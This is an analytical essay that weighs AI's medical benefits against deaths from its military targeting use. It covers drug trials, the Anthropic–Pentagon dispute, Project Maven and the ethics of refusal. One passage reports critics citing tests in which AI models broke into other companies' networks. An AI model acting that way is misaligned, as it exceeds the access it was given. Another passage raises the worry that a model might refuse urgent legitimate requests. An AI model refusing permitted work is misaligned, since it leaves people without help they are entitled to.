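In most years disease kills far more people than war does, so a modest medical advance can save more lives than a large improvement in how armies choose targets. *The top 10 causes of death* (2026), from the World Health Organization (WHO), counts 61 million deaths worldwide in 2023. Preventing 1% of that number would save about 600,000 lives a year, roughly two and a half times the number of people who died in organised violence in 2025.

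Ten causes accounted for 33 million of the deaths. The seven largest were:

| Cause | Deaths in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease (blocked heart arteries) | 9.5 million |
| Stroke | 6.8 million |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 3.6 million |
| Lower respiratory infections, such as pneumonia | 2.7 million |
| Alzheimer's disease and other dementias | 2.1 million |
| Diabetes | 2.0 million |
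| Lung and airway cancers | 1.8 million |

Medicine postpones deaths by very different amounts. If a heart drug gives an 85-year-old two more years and a vaccine gives a toddler another 70, each has prevented one death this year. A comparison of patients saved with people killed in airstrikes should therefore include years of life as well as deaths.

### The case for a compressed century

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, makes the optimistic case in detail. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most fields and can work on its own for weeks. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. His argument has five steps:

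1. A few discoveries drive most progress in biology. He guesses that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as gene editing, accounts for more than half of it.
2. A shortage of talent limits how often these discoveries happen. The same few people make many of them, and some come late. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.
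3. AI would supply the talent. It would design experiments and direct people or robots to run them, and major discoveries would come at least ten times as fast. That would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten.
4. Clinical trials would take less time because the treatments would work better. Many trials are huge because the drugs barely work and the benefit is hard to detect. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months.
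5. Health systems would use the results, as they generally do with new drugs.

On this basis, Amodei expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, prevent Alzheimer's, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, and perhaps double the human lifespan. He gives no total for lives saved, but if such advances ended deaths from lower respiratory infections and dementia, and nearly all deaths from lung cancer, they would prevent about 6.5 million deaths a year at 2023 levels, more than a tenth of the world total.

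He also lists several limits on the speed of progress. Experiments have to wait for cells and animals to grow, good data are often missing, and some biological systems are too complex to predict. Laws and institutions also slow progress, though some of his examples, such as clinical trial rules, protect patients as well as delaying cures. Because of these limits, he expects a tenfold acceleration and is very sceptical of a hundredfold one.

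Amodei says his list of predictions has no rigorous method behind it, and his figure of a 95% fall in cancer deaths seems high even on his own assumptions. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by 87% in a century, and a 95% fall would take nearly 150 years, so compressing a century of ordinary progress would not be enough.

### How the forecast looks in 2026

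Amodei's five-to-ten-year period begins only when such an AI exists, which he thought could happen as early as 2026. It has probably not begun, because GPT-6 Astra still failed most of a set of office tasks in September. It is too early to say the forecast has failed, but its assumptions about what causes delay can be checked against the record of AI in drug development.

As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment on which the agency should decide in early 2027. IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug makers, reports that zasocitinib beat an approved rival in a late-stage trial in June. But its developers relied largely on physics-based modelling, and psoriasis rarely kills. Rentosertib is more relevant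 to mortality because it targets a lung-scarring disease that is often fatal. In a mid-stage trial, patients on the highest dose gained 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20.3. It is still unknown whether the drug helps patients live longer.

*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026) describes AI's clinical impact so far as "disappointingly limited". Venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, according to *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), but very few of the resulting drugs have passed Phase II trials, where a drug must first show that it works in patients.

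Improving the success rate in Phase II could get many more drugs through trials than improving it in Phase I. By the tracker's figures, about 70% of drugs pass Phase I, which mainly tests safety, 33% of those pass Phase II, and 25% to 30% of the drugs that reach Phase III pass it. Of 100 drugs that enter trials, about six get through all three phases. AI-discovered drugs have so far done better than others in Phase I, although *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) warns that this advantage may not last. If AI raised the Phase I success rate to 90% and changed nothing else, about eight drugs would get through. If it doubled the Phase II rate instead, about 13 would.

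Shaywitz (2026) explains in *AI in Drug R&D* that most AI work goes into finding molecules that bind to a target in the body, because good data are plentiful there. Scientists already know of more than a million such molecules, but only thousands of drugs are on the market. Daphne Koller, an AI researcher who founded the drug company insitro, thinks choosing the right target is the harder problem, because nobody understands human disease well enough. She compares the current use of AI to making keys for the wrong locks. About a quarter of the drug-target pairs in development in 2024 involved only 37 targets.

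Amodei anticipated this objection. He has in mind a virtual biologist that would both analyse data and invent ways to collect better data, and he thinks sceptics picture only the analysis. Koller also wants better measurements of human biology and expects AI to transform health eventually, so she and Amodei differ mainly over timing.

Koller has the stronger argument for slow diseases. If a trial of an Alzheimer's drug has to follow patients for four years, researchers can use the results of one round to plan the next only once in a decade, no matter how many drugs they test at the same time. Amodei hopes that simulations or better laboratory models will reduce the number of rounds needed. A blood test that showed early whether a drug was working would also help, but Shaywitz points out that researchers must first show that the test predicts what happens to patients, which takes years of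 tracking both test results and patients' health. Amodei's timetable is more plausible for infections, and for cancers in which a strong treatment shows its effect within months.

Primack and Rychlewski report that AI advocates oppose slowing the most advanced models because that would delay life-saving medicines. How many deaths a slowdown would cause depends partly on what holds those medicines back. If better models would prevent 600,000 deaths a year, delaying them by a year could lead to 600,000 more deaths. But where trials hold medicines back, getting a better model a year earlier brings the medicine forward by less than a year, and perhaps not at all.

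### What trials have shown so far

The clearest evidence that AI has saved lives comes from a randomized trial of 39 doctors and 15,965 hospital patients, reported in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024). Software read the patients' electrocardiograms and alerted doctors to those with the highest predicted risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the group with alerts had died, compared with 4.3% in the group without, or about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Patients with high-risk electrocardiograms received more intensive care when their doctors got the alerts, which may explain the lower death rate.

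That is good evidence, but the result was only just statistically significant, and the true reduction in the death rate could be anywhere from 1% to 30%. A hospital also needs intensive-care beds to act on a warning. Another randomised trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, used AI to detect hearts that pump weakly and found no significant difference in deaths (4.3% with AI and 4.5% without).

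Other evidence of lives saved is weaker. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, searched for studies of AI that advised staff in working hospitals and clinics, and found only nine good enough to include. Four reported fewer deaths, but three of those had not assigned patients at random. The largest of these three covered 19 US hospitals, where software scored patients every hour and nurses reviewed the scores remotely. The system prevented an estimated three deaths per 1,000 eligible patients.

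Random assignment matters because patients who get extra attention may differ from those who do not. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* studied 2,906 patients on general wards who triggered an AI alert. After adjusting for other differences, it found about a third fewer deaths among patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours than among the rest. But staff may have left some patients alone because those patients were already dying, and adjustment cannot fully remove that kind of bias.

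Several larger or more famous results do not yet include deaths. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women, which HealthDay (2026) summarises, doctors who read mammograms with AI support missed no more cancers than pairs of doctors without it. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which indicate what screening missed, affected 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that AI support detected 29% more cancers and reduced image-reading work by 44%. Earlier detection may save lives, but some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women who had them.

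A personalised melanoma therapy from Moderna and Merck is further along than most drugs involving AI. The companies use AI to choose which features of a patient's tumour the therapy should attack. AJMC's *Moderna, Merck mRNA Cancer Vaccine Succeeds in Late-Stage Trial* (2026) describes a Phase III trial with 1,137 patients. Two thirds received the therapy with an existing drug, and the rest received the existing drug alone. The combination kept patients free of recurrence for longer. The medical reference service epocrates reports that the researchers are still evaluating whether it helps patients live longer. Even if it does, the trial will not show how many deaths AI prevented, because no group received a version whose targets were chosen without AI.

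### A language model in Kenyan clinics

The mortality results above come from narrow software that reads heart tracings or hospital records. The best trials of language models in ordinary care took place at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. A tool there called AI Consult used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read clinicians' notes as they typed and warn them about possible mistakes.

An early study by Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), from Penda Health, OpenAI and Nairobi County, was encouraging. Across about 40,000 visits, clinicians with the AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds* (Muriuki, 2025).

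A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether patients did better when clinicians had the tool. It randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, which was not a significant difference. According to epocrates, hospital admissions and deaths were also similar, although reviewers judged the notes and treatment plans to be better with the tool.

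So fewer documented errors did not lead to a measurable benefit for patients. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, and many errors may be harmless. The trial was also too small to detect a modest effect. To reliably detect a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.7%, researchers would need roughly 30,000 patients in each group. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one might do better. Individual patients may already have benefited. A clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool prompted her to refer a seriously ill child she would otherwise have sent home.

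The trials so far show that AI can save lives in some hospitals, but nobody can responsibly estimate a worldwide total from them. The lives that language models have saved are even harder to count.

### When a cheap treatment already exists

Sceptics argue that many people die of treatable diseases because they are poor, live far from a clinic, or have a government that spends little on health, and that better AI models do not remove those causes.

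Diarrhoeal disease kills mainly through dehydration, which health workers have long treated with oral rehydration, a cheap mixture of clean water, sugar and salts. Yet WHO still ranks the disease as the fifth largest cause of death in low-income countries. Deaths from it there roughly halved between 2000 and 2023, mostly before frontier models existed, so health systems can make great progress without such models.

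In another invented example, 200 children have severe diarrhoea. Of these, 100 get proper treatment, and two of them die. The other 100 get none, and 20 die. A perfect new drug that reached only the children who already get treatment would save two lives. Getting the existing treatment to half of the untreated children would save nine. Doing that depends on whether the village shop has the packets, whether the water is clean and whether a parent knows what to do.

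AI could help with some of this, for example by forecasting which districts will run out of supplies or advising a parent by phone in a local language. It cannot pay for a well or make an official buy the packets. Amodei accepts much of this argument. He is less confident that AI can end poverty than that it can invent treatments, and he names corruption and weak institutions among the obstacles. He would consider it "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for everyone else.

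His best reply is that an invention can make delivery easier. People can catch malaria repeatedly and need treatment every time, so an effective one-dose vaccine would be much simpler to deliver. AI might also help charities and governments find the most effective programmes and plan supply routes. Smallpox disappeared because a vaccine existed and health workers took it everywhere.

The sceptical case applies to more than infections. Between 2000 and 2023, deaths from ischaemic heart disease fell by 18% in high-income countries and deaths from stroke fell by 26%, even as their populations aged. In lower-middle-income countries, both roughly doubled. Growing and ageing populations explain part of the increase, but doctors clearly know how to prevent many of these deaths. Alzheimer's is different because no country has a cure to distribute, so new knowledge could save people whom better access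 to existing medicine cannot.

### Do these benefits depend on military work?

Suppose civilian AI will prevent 600,000 deaths a year and a company's military work causes 2,000. The prevented deaths count in favour of the military work only to the extent that they depend on it. These numbers therefore justify the work only if refusing it would mean that civilian AI prevented over 2,000 fewer deaths a year, or more than one in 300.

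That threshold is low, so the argument appeals to anyone who expects enormous medical benefits. But nobody can measure a dependence that small, and military work could just as easily reduce the civilian benefit by one part in 300, for example by taking up engineers' time or making foreign hospitals distrust the company. If civilian AI prevented only 1,000 deaths a year, even complete dependence would not offset 2,000 deaths. Defenders of military work therefore need good reasons to think that the civilian benefit depends on it, and they have proposed four.

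**Revenue.** Profits from military contracts could pay for the models that scientists use. But the July 2025 contracts were worth at most $200 million to each company, while Anthropic feared that the government's retaliation would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The Pentagon's money also comes with no promise to spend it on medicine. Investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies, so promising medical work seems unlikely to stop for lack of a defence contract. A smaller developer with few other customers could make a better case that it needs military revenue to fund such work.

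**Protection from rivals.** Amodei's argument for giving democracies a military lead in AI also applies to medicine, because medical research would suffer if a hostile power conquered democracies or destroyed their data centres. Civilian benefits therefore depend on adequate defence, but much less on one company's contribution to it when the Pentagon can buy from several others. Developers may also need the government's help to stop spies from stealing their models, but they can ask for that without supplying software that proposes targets.

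Amodei wants to offer countries all the benefits of AI if they stop competing with the democracies. If those benefits include medicines, people whose governments refuse the offer could die of curable diseases. He also wants AI's medical advances to reach the whole developing world quickly, so he may not intend to withhold vaccines from anyone. But these two aims conflict, because countries have little reason to accept an offer of something they will get anyway. A cancer treatment would also work equally well whichever country discovered it, which weakens the claim that patients need democracies to win the race.

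**State support.** Governments can help developers obtain electricity, building permits and health data, and may do more for companies that help the armed forces. They also have their own reasons to want better medicine, so a health ministry could share anonymous patient records with researchers under a contract unrelated to defence. State support depends on military help only where officials make that help a condition, and no published contract terms include such a condition.

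**Political permission** has the best evidence of the four, which comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. President Trump's order to stop using Claude also covered civilian agencies such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, so a company that refuses a military demand can lose civilian work too.

But the agency could switch to another company's model, so the loss to public health may have been small. Anthropic's existing military work had also not been enough to keep the government's goodwill. The company would have had to drop its last two limits as well, and the government could still have made another demand later.

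## Do fewer people die if a company takes part or if it refuses?

A company's effect on deaths is the number of people who die when an armed force uses the company's model, minus the number who would have died if the force had used the next-best supplier's. If the result is negative, taking part saves lives. If a rival's model would lead to the same attacks, the result is zero, even if those attacks kill thousands.

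### Two examples with invented numbers

Suppose an army could use a company's model, a rival's slightly worse model, or its older tools. Suppose also that each attack on a wrongly identified target kills five civilians. The examples include only those deaths.

| | Attacks a year | Attacks on wrong targets | Civilians killed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older tools | 400 | 8 (2%) | 40 |
| The company's model | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 50 |
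| The rival's model | 1,000 | 12 (1.2%) | 60 |

In Example 1, the rival's model is slightly less accurate than the company's. If the company refuses and the rival takes over at once, 60 civilians die each year instead of 50, so taking part saves ten lives a year. This assumes the number of attacks stays the same. If the company's model is also faster to use, and the army makes 1,300 attacks with it, 13 are wrong and 65 civilians die, which is more than with the rival's less accurate model. At 1,200 attacks, the company's model would lead to 60 deaths, the same as the rival's.

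**Example 2: a delay of six months.** Suppose the rival needs six months to get ready, and the army uses its older tools until then. The army kills 20 civilians in that time, but would have killed 25 with the company's model, so the refusal has saved five lives. With the rival's model, the army then kills five more civilians every six months than it would have with the company's, so a year after the refusal the death toll is the same either way. After two years, 110 civilians have died instead of 100. If the rival's model had been as good as the company's, 95 would have died.

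The delay saves lives here only because the army attacks less often with its older tools. If it had made 1,000 attacks a year with them, at the same 2% error rate, 50 civilians would have died during the delay instead of 25.

### After Google left Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. The Intercept (2019) reported that managers told staff it was "only" a $9 million project, but leaks later showed that executives thought it could bring in $250 million a year. Fortune (2018) reported that more than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract, and at least a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff there would be no follow-on contract after March 2019.

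The withdrawal hurt the Pentagon at first. Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley* described the department as "reeling from being spurned by a tech giant". But AI News (2019) reported in December that Palantir had taken up the work. Palantir was not a direct substitute. It built the screen that officers use, while Microsoft, Amazon and others made the models that recognise objects, as Katrina Manson explains in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026).

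Those models had trouble identifying people and objects. Maven's backers had wanted software that could tell men, women and children apart, but Microsoft at one point found finer distinctions too hard and used just two categories, people and vehicles. The algorithms also could not tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, which experienced drone analysts could do. Nobody has published a comparison with Google's software, so it is unknown whether Google's engineers would have done better.

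There is no sign that the withdrawal reduced the number of attacks, and US strikes in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there. According to Lawfare, Maven became exempt from freedom of information requests soon after the controversy, which made it harder for the public to follow the project. The timing does not prove that the protest caused the exemption.

### After Anthropic refused

Anthropic would not drop its two red lines, and the government banned its products on 27 February 2026. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day, but replacing Anthropic as a supplier took months.

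Forecasts of how long it would take to replace Anthropic's tools varied widely. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) cited people familiar with the dispute who said before the ban that it could take three months, or twelve or more. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that in March the head of a government contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. On 10 September Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved, and that Maven had moved "months ago", as Vincent reported. By 5 October the BBC had learned that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The whole change took a little over seven months, less time than the contractor's head had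 estimated for certification alone.

US forces kept using Claude during the change, so they did not go without a frontier model. On 17 March, Cameron Stanley said that even starting the transition in the Iran operations would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The airstrikes ended in April, so Anthropic's refusal probably prevented few attacks in that war, if any. It caused no delay like the one in Example 2.

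The Pentagon has not published what the replacement cost. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel, an official told Air Force Times, and developers lost Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the software agents they had built with it. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven.

Replacing Claude may also have reduced safety. People who use a model for months learn which answers to distrust. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, who worried about "a slightly heightened risk of automation bias" early in the switch. Staff might watch for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. This could cause more deaths for a while, even if the new model were better.

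Accounts differ on which model is better. One contractor called Claude the best and said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster. Neither view is neutral, because Michael had pushed for the change and contractors had built their work around Claude. Neither account includes an error rate for targets, which is needed for Example 1.

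### Looser terms, mostly

The replacement terms are looser on weapons. Anthropic had ruled out lethal autonomous warfare. The wording in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law or policy requires human control. OpenAI relies on its cloud-only rule and its own safety software to prevent the system from directing such weapons in other cases.

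The comparison is closer on surveillance. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause against deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data that the government buys. The clause seems to cover the purchase of browsing histories, which the original wording did not rule out. It applies only to intentional surveillance, but it does limit something the law largely allows.

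Google's deal, signed in late April, is weaker than both. It says the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. Google must also help adjust its safety filters when the government asks, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks the phrase "not intended for" binds nobody. He also cautioned that other clauses might undermine OpenAI's assurances, because OpenAI had published less of its contract than was known of Google's (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

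These differences probably had little effect on deaths in 2026, because none of the terms restricted decision support. They would matter more if the Pentagon began putting such models in control of weapons. A Google DeepMind researcher told Fortune that today's models are too slow and too large to run on a drone. He was more worried that contracts like Google's would become normal before better models arrived.

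### Four positions

Michael and Hegseth think companies should **take part without setting their own limits**. After Anthropic asked Palantir about the Venezuela raid, Michael wondered what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight like this one" and left American troops at risk. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), he says he wants several suppliers, all on the same terms. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, extends Hegseth's argument about elected leaders by pointing out that even a plain ban on targeting innocent civilians requires somebody to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting.

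The danger Michael describes is real, since a model might refuse an urgent and legitimate request. But the Pentagon has ways to protect the troops other than removing the company's limits. It can test for refusals before a battle, and with several suppliers it can switch models if one refuses.

A company can **take part with limits**, as Anthropic and OpenAI both say they do. OpenAI argues that the armed forces need strong models because their adversaries are adopting AI, and that a supplier can help without removing its safeguards. It said it had stayed out of classified work until it thought those safeguards were ready. This position could save more lives than any of the others if the limits stop the most dangerous uses and the model is better than its rivals at all the other uses.

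In principle, a company can refuse only lethal uses and still help with rescue, logistics and cyber defence. A supplier of earthquake-mapping software can do this fairly easily, but it is much harder with a frontier model, because the same model can schedule fuel deliveries or rank targets. Google came closest to this approach after 2018. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) describes its new policy, and The Intercept (2018) noted that the company had not ruled out other military AI contracts. In February 2026 Google left a $100 million drone-swarm contest after an internal ethics review, but two months later it signed its classified deal. The Next Web doubted that the distinction between building weapons and selling general access means much on a network the company cannot see.

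One option is to refuse all military work. The Google employees who protested in 2018 wanted the company and its contractors never to build "warfare technology". In April 2026, more than 600 employees made a slightly narrower request, writing to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to ask him to reject all classified work. They reasoned that Google could not know how a secret customer used its models, so no promise about harmful uses could be reliable. This is a strong argument, since Anthropic could not find out whether Claude had played a part in the Minab strike. But a company that refuses gives up any chance to make the tools safer, and the customer can still turn to other suppliers.

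### Is Anthropic a hypocrite?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accused supporters of government control of AI of hypocrisy, writing that everyone who had favoured it now opposed it. Wiblin (2026), who presents a podcast on AI and other global problems, replies that what the government does with its control also matters. A person can want a fire chief to have the power to close streets and still object when the chief closes them to collect bribes. Someone can favour public oversight of AI training without wanting officials to force a company to allow mass surveillance. People can also support a decision-making process and oppose one of its results.

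Wiblin also replies to Luckey. He accepts that the Pentagon might reasonably prefer a supplier with fewer conditions and end Anthropic's contract, but he objects to punishing the company for refusing. He argues that a state is less democratic if it can compel people to do work they oppose. He also cites a poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support company limits on military use as to say the armed forces should decide for themselves.

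In *Selective Virtue* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Scott Rutter, a retired US Army officer, criticizes Anthropic for letting its model support a campaign that hit more than 1,700 targets in its first 72 hours while objecting to autonomous targeting and domestic spying. He calls this "risk management dressed as moral philosophy". He also thinks a company that predicts AI will cause mass unemployment, and builds it anyway, has no moral authority over how the military uses it.

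Wiblin answers Andreessen but not Rutter. Rutter's point about jobs is a distraction, because a company can be wrong about employment and still be right that its model is too unreliable to control a weapon. His point about Iran is better. Anthropic did not contradict itself, since it never said it opposed war, but its two limits do not protect people from attacks that a human approved.

### Will someone else do it?

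Both cases support the claim that a rival will do the work if a company refuses. Rutter thinks that refusal moves the work to foreign powers or to "domestic competitors with weaker commitments", and the Google deal of 2026 partly supports his view. The claim is strongest when many firms can do the job. Google was one of several that could analyse drone footage, while Claude was harder to replace because it was the only frontier model on the classified networks. The Pentagon now has several suppliers, so the next company to refuse will probably be easier to replace than Anthropic was.

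But this argument also weakens the case for taking part. If a rival's model would lead to just as many deaths, the company saves nobody by supplying its own. A company that claims to save lives by taking part has to show that the rival's model would lead to more deaths, and no company has published evidence of that.

The argument can also become true because every company relies on it. While Anthropic insisted on its limits in February 2026, the other three companies were negotiating their own terms, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). If all four had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have had no other frontier supplier quickly available. It might have accepted the limits, used weaker models or tried to compel the companies by law. One company's refusal can therefore have little effect even when a joint refusal would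 have a large one.

### Can insiders change how armed forces use AI?

A company's engineers can improve the product. The leaders of Clarifai, a New York start-up, told Manson that the Marine colonel in charge of Maven had persuaded them that more accurate AI would lead to better results in battle, though several of their employees were still uncomfortable with the project. Maven's algorithms later improved, especially during the war in Ukraine, which is some evidence that suppliers' technical work can reduce misidentification. The checks that Palantir helped Central Command add to Maven after Minab are better evidence, because they deal directly with civilian sites. But Central Command had to want those checks, and it acted after the school was destroyed.

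Suppliers have had less influence over policy. OpenAI won its surveillance clause within days of signing, after protests from its staff and customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). OpenAI told the government that it should not blacklist Anthropic, but the government did anyway. No frontier AI company is publicly known to have persuaded the Pentagon to spend longer checking each target.

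Employees have lost influence since 2018. The 2026 letter at Google gathered about a thousand signatures, a quarter of the 2018 total, and the company told staff that it "proudly" works with the armed forces. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, and called the result "shameful". Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, blames the loss of influence on layoffs and the closure of many internal mailing lists, which makes staff harder to organise. Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had "deserved more deliberation than they got". A company loses talent when such people resign, but it also loses the employees most likely to object next time.

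### Norms and legitimacy

Some people who favour refusal expect it to change what other companies are willing to do. Google's 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons is the best test so far. It kept Google wary of defence work for years, but it did not stop Microsoft, Amazon or Palantir from doing such work, and Google dropped it in February 2025. Anthropic's stand in 2026 had mixed results. OpenAI publicly adopted the same two red lines and added a third, but Google signed weaker terms even though more than 900 of its employees had asked it to support Anthropic's red lines. The government's retaliation against Anthropic also gave other suppliers a reason not to copy it.

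A norm that depends on companies can disappear when one of them changes its policy. Rutter therefore wants an independent panel of technologists, military officers, legislators and lawyers to set binding standards, including how much control humans must have over an attack. Whatever the faults of his case against Anthropic, such standards would protect civilians better than a company's promise, which its next chief executive could withdraw.

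Critics of participation also worry that a firm with a reputation for caution makes military AI more acceptable, so that armed forces use more of it. One contractor said that Pentagon IT staff had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI" before the order to remove Claude. This suggests that Claude increased adoption, but perhaps because it was useful, not because people thought Anthropic was careful. The evidence is clearer that suppliers make it easier for one another to sign military contracts. Google could defend its deal by pointing out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. If a cautious company's entry brings in others, its effect on deaths includes some of the deaths their models cause or prevent.

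Heidy Khlaaf also objects on grounds of legitimacy to companies forecasting their own risks for the Pentagon. She calls it a "subversion of democratic processes" when they take over judgements with "life-or-death consequences". According to the AI Now Institute, she questioned whether such firms are fit to help design safeguards, citing cases in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' networks during tests. Her objection applies even to a company that means well. A supplier could meet part of it by submitting its military models to independent testers who can block their use.

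### If refusal saves no one

If ten soldiers line up to shoot an unarmed prisoner, and any one of their bullets would kill him, no soldier can save him by refusing. Most people would still say that each soldier ought to refuse. Each owes it to the prisoner not to take part in his murder, even if the other nine will shoot. An engineer who believes that an army kills civilians wrongfully can reason the same way about a targeting system. Software Ethics Casebook quotes the Google employees' 2018 letter: "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties."

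The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a harder example in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he declines, a more zealous chemist will take the job and make faster progress. If only the consequences matter, he should accept. Williams thought that people also have a special responsibility for their own actions and cannot treat their deepest commitments as one more item in a calculation.

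A defender of participation can reply that the soldiers know they are committing murder, while a company's model may help an army defend a country lawfully. Objecting to wrongful killing does not settle which killings are wrongful. The defender can also say that George's refusal protects his conscience but not the people whom the other chemist's weapons will kill. If staying in the job would save ten civilians a year, those ten might reasonably ask why his integrity should count for more than their lives. Almost everyone also contributes to war in some way, if only by paying taxes, so a complete ban on contributing would be impossible to follow.

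The last reply is the weakest, because contributions differ. A taxpayer has little choice and doesn't know which attack the money will pay for, whereas an engineer who improves a target list knows its purpose and can resign. The reply about lives is stronger, but only if taking part would save someone. An employee who stays because a rival's system would be worse relies on a comparison that no AI company has published, and usually has a financial interest in staying.

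## Do today's military contracts show what AGI would be used for?

Some critics treat the military contracts as a preview of AGI. They seldom set the argument out in full, but it runs roughly like this:

1. AI developers promise that AGI will save lives.
2. The same developers already sell models to armed forces, which use them to help choose targets.
3. What customers do with early versions of a technology shows what they will mainly do with its most powerful versions.
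4. So people will use AGI mainly to kill.

The first two premises are true, but the first adds little, since the rest of the argument would be just as strong if no developer had ever promised to cure anything. The third premise, which usually goes unstated, is the weak one.

Without it, the argument shows only that armed forces will probably use AGI for some killing, which is hard to doubt. The Intercept's *Musk Warns of Killer AI* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that Claude "suggested hundreds of targets" in Iran, with coordinates and an order of priority. An army that has used a weaker model this way is unlikely to stop when it gets a better one. But the conclusion would still be false if hospitals used AGI to save a hundred times as many people as armed forces killed with it.

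The Intercept's complaint does not depend on the third premise. The article says that talk of a future machine uprising distracts from the people AI is already helping to kill, and expresses doubt that AGI will ever exist. William Fitzgerald, who helped organise the 2018 protest at Google, recalls the company "promising a future that would never come". A promise about AGI is no excuse for a death today, but the complaint does not show what people would do with AGI if it arrived.

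### Evidence that fits both outcomes

An observation should change a forecast only if it is more likely under one outcome than under the other. Call the outcome harmful if AGI raises total deaths and beneficial if it lowers them, and start from even odds. Suppose there is a 0.95 chance of seeing today's military contracts if the outcome will be harmful, and a 0.85 chance if it will be beneficial. Both numbers are invented. Bayes' theorem then gives:

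P(harmful, given the contracts) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 0.475 / 0.900 ≈ 0.53

Learning about the contracts moves the forecast from 50% to 53%.

The 0.85 is high because armed forces buy almost every useful general technology, including trucks, computers and antibiotics. The US government pushed drug companies to mass-produce penicillin in time for the Normandy landings in 1944, and few people would now call penicillin a military technology. Developers also have the same reasons to sign (money, patriotism and the government's goodwill) whether AGI later turns out well or badly. A critic who thinks a developer of beneficial AGI would probably have stayed away from armies can choose a lower number. At 0.5, the forecast rises to 66%, so the two sides should be arguing about whether 0.85 is right.

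The same Pentagon office awarded contracts to all four companies within weeks of one another for much the same task, so anyone who knew about the first could have guessed the others. The contracts are therefore not four separate pieces of evidence, and counting them that way would wrongly raise the forecast to 61%.

More telling evidence would be much likelier under one outcome. The likelihoods below are also invented, and each row starts again from even odds:

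| Observation | Likelihood if harmful | Likelihood if beneficial | Chance of harm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers sell to armed forces | 0.95 | 0.85 | 53% |
| Armed forces let general-purpose models attack without human approval | 0.60 | 0.30 | 67% |
| A developer gives most of its computing power to military work | 0.20 | 0.04 | 83% |
| Major powers obey a strict limit on military AI that costs them an advantage | 0.10 | 0.30 | 25% |

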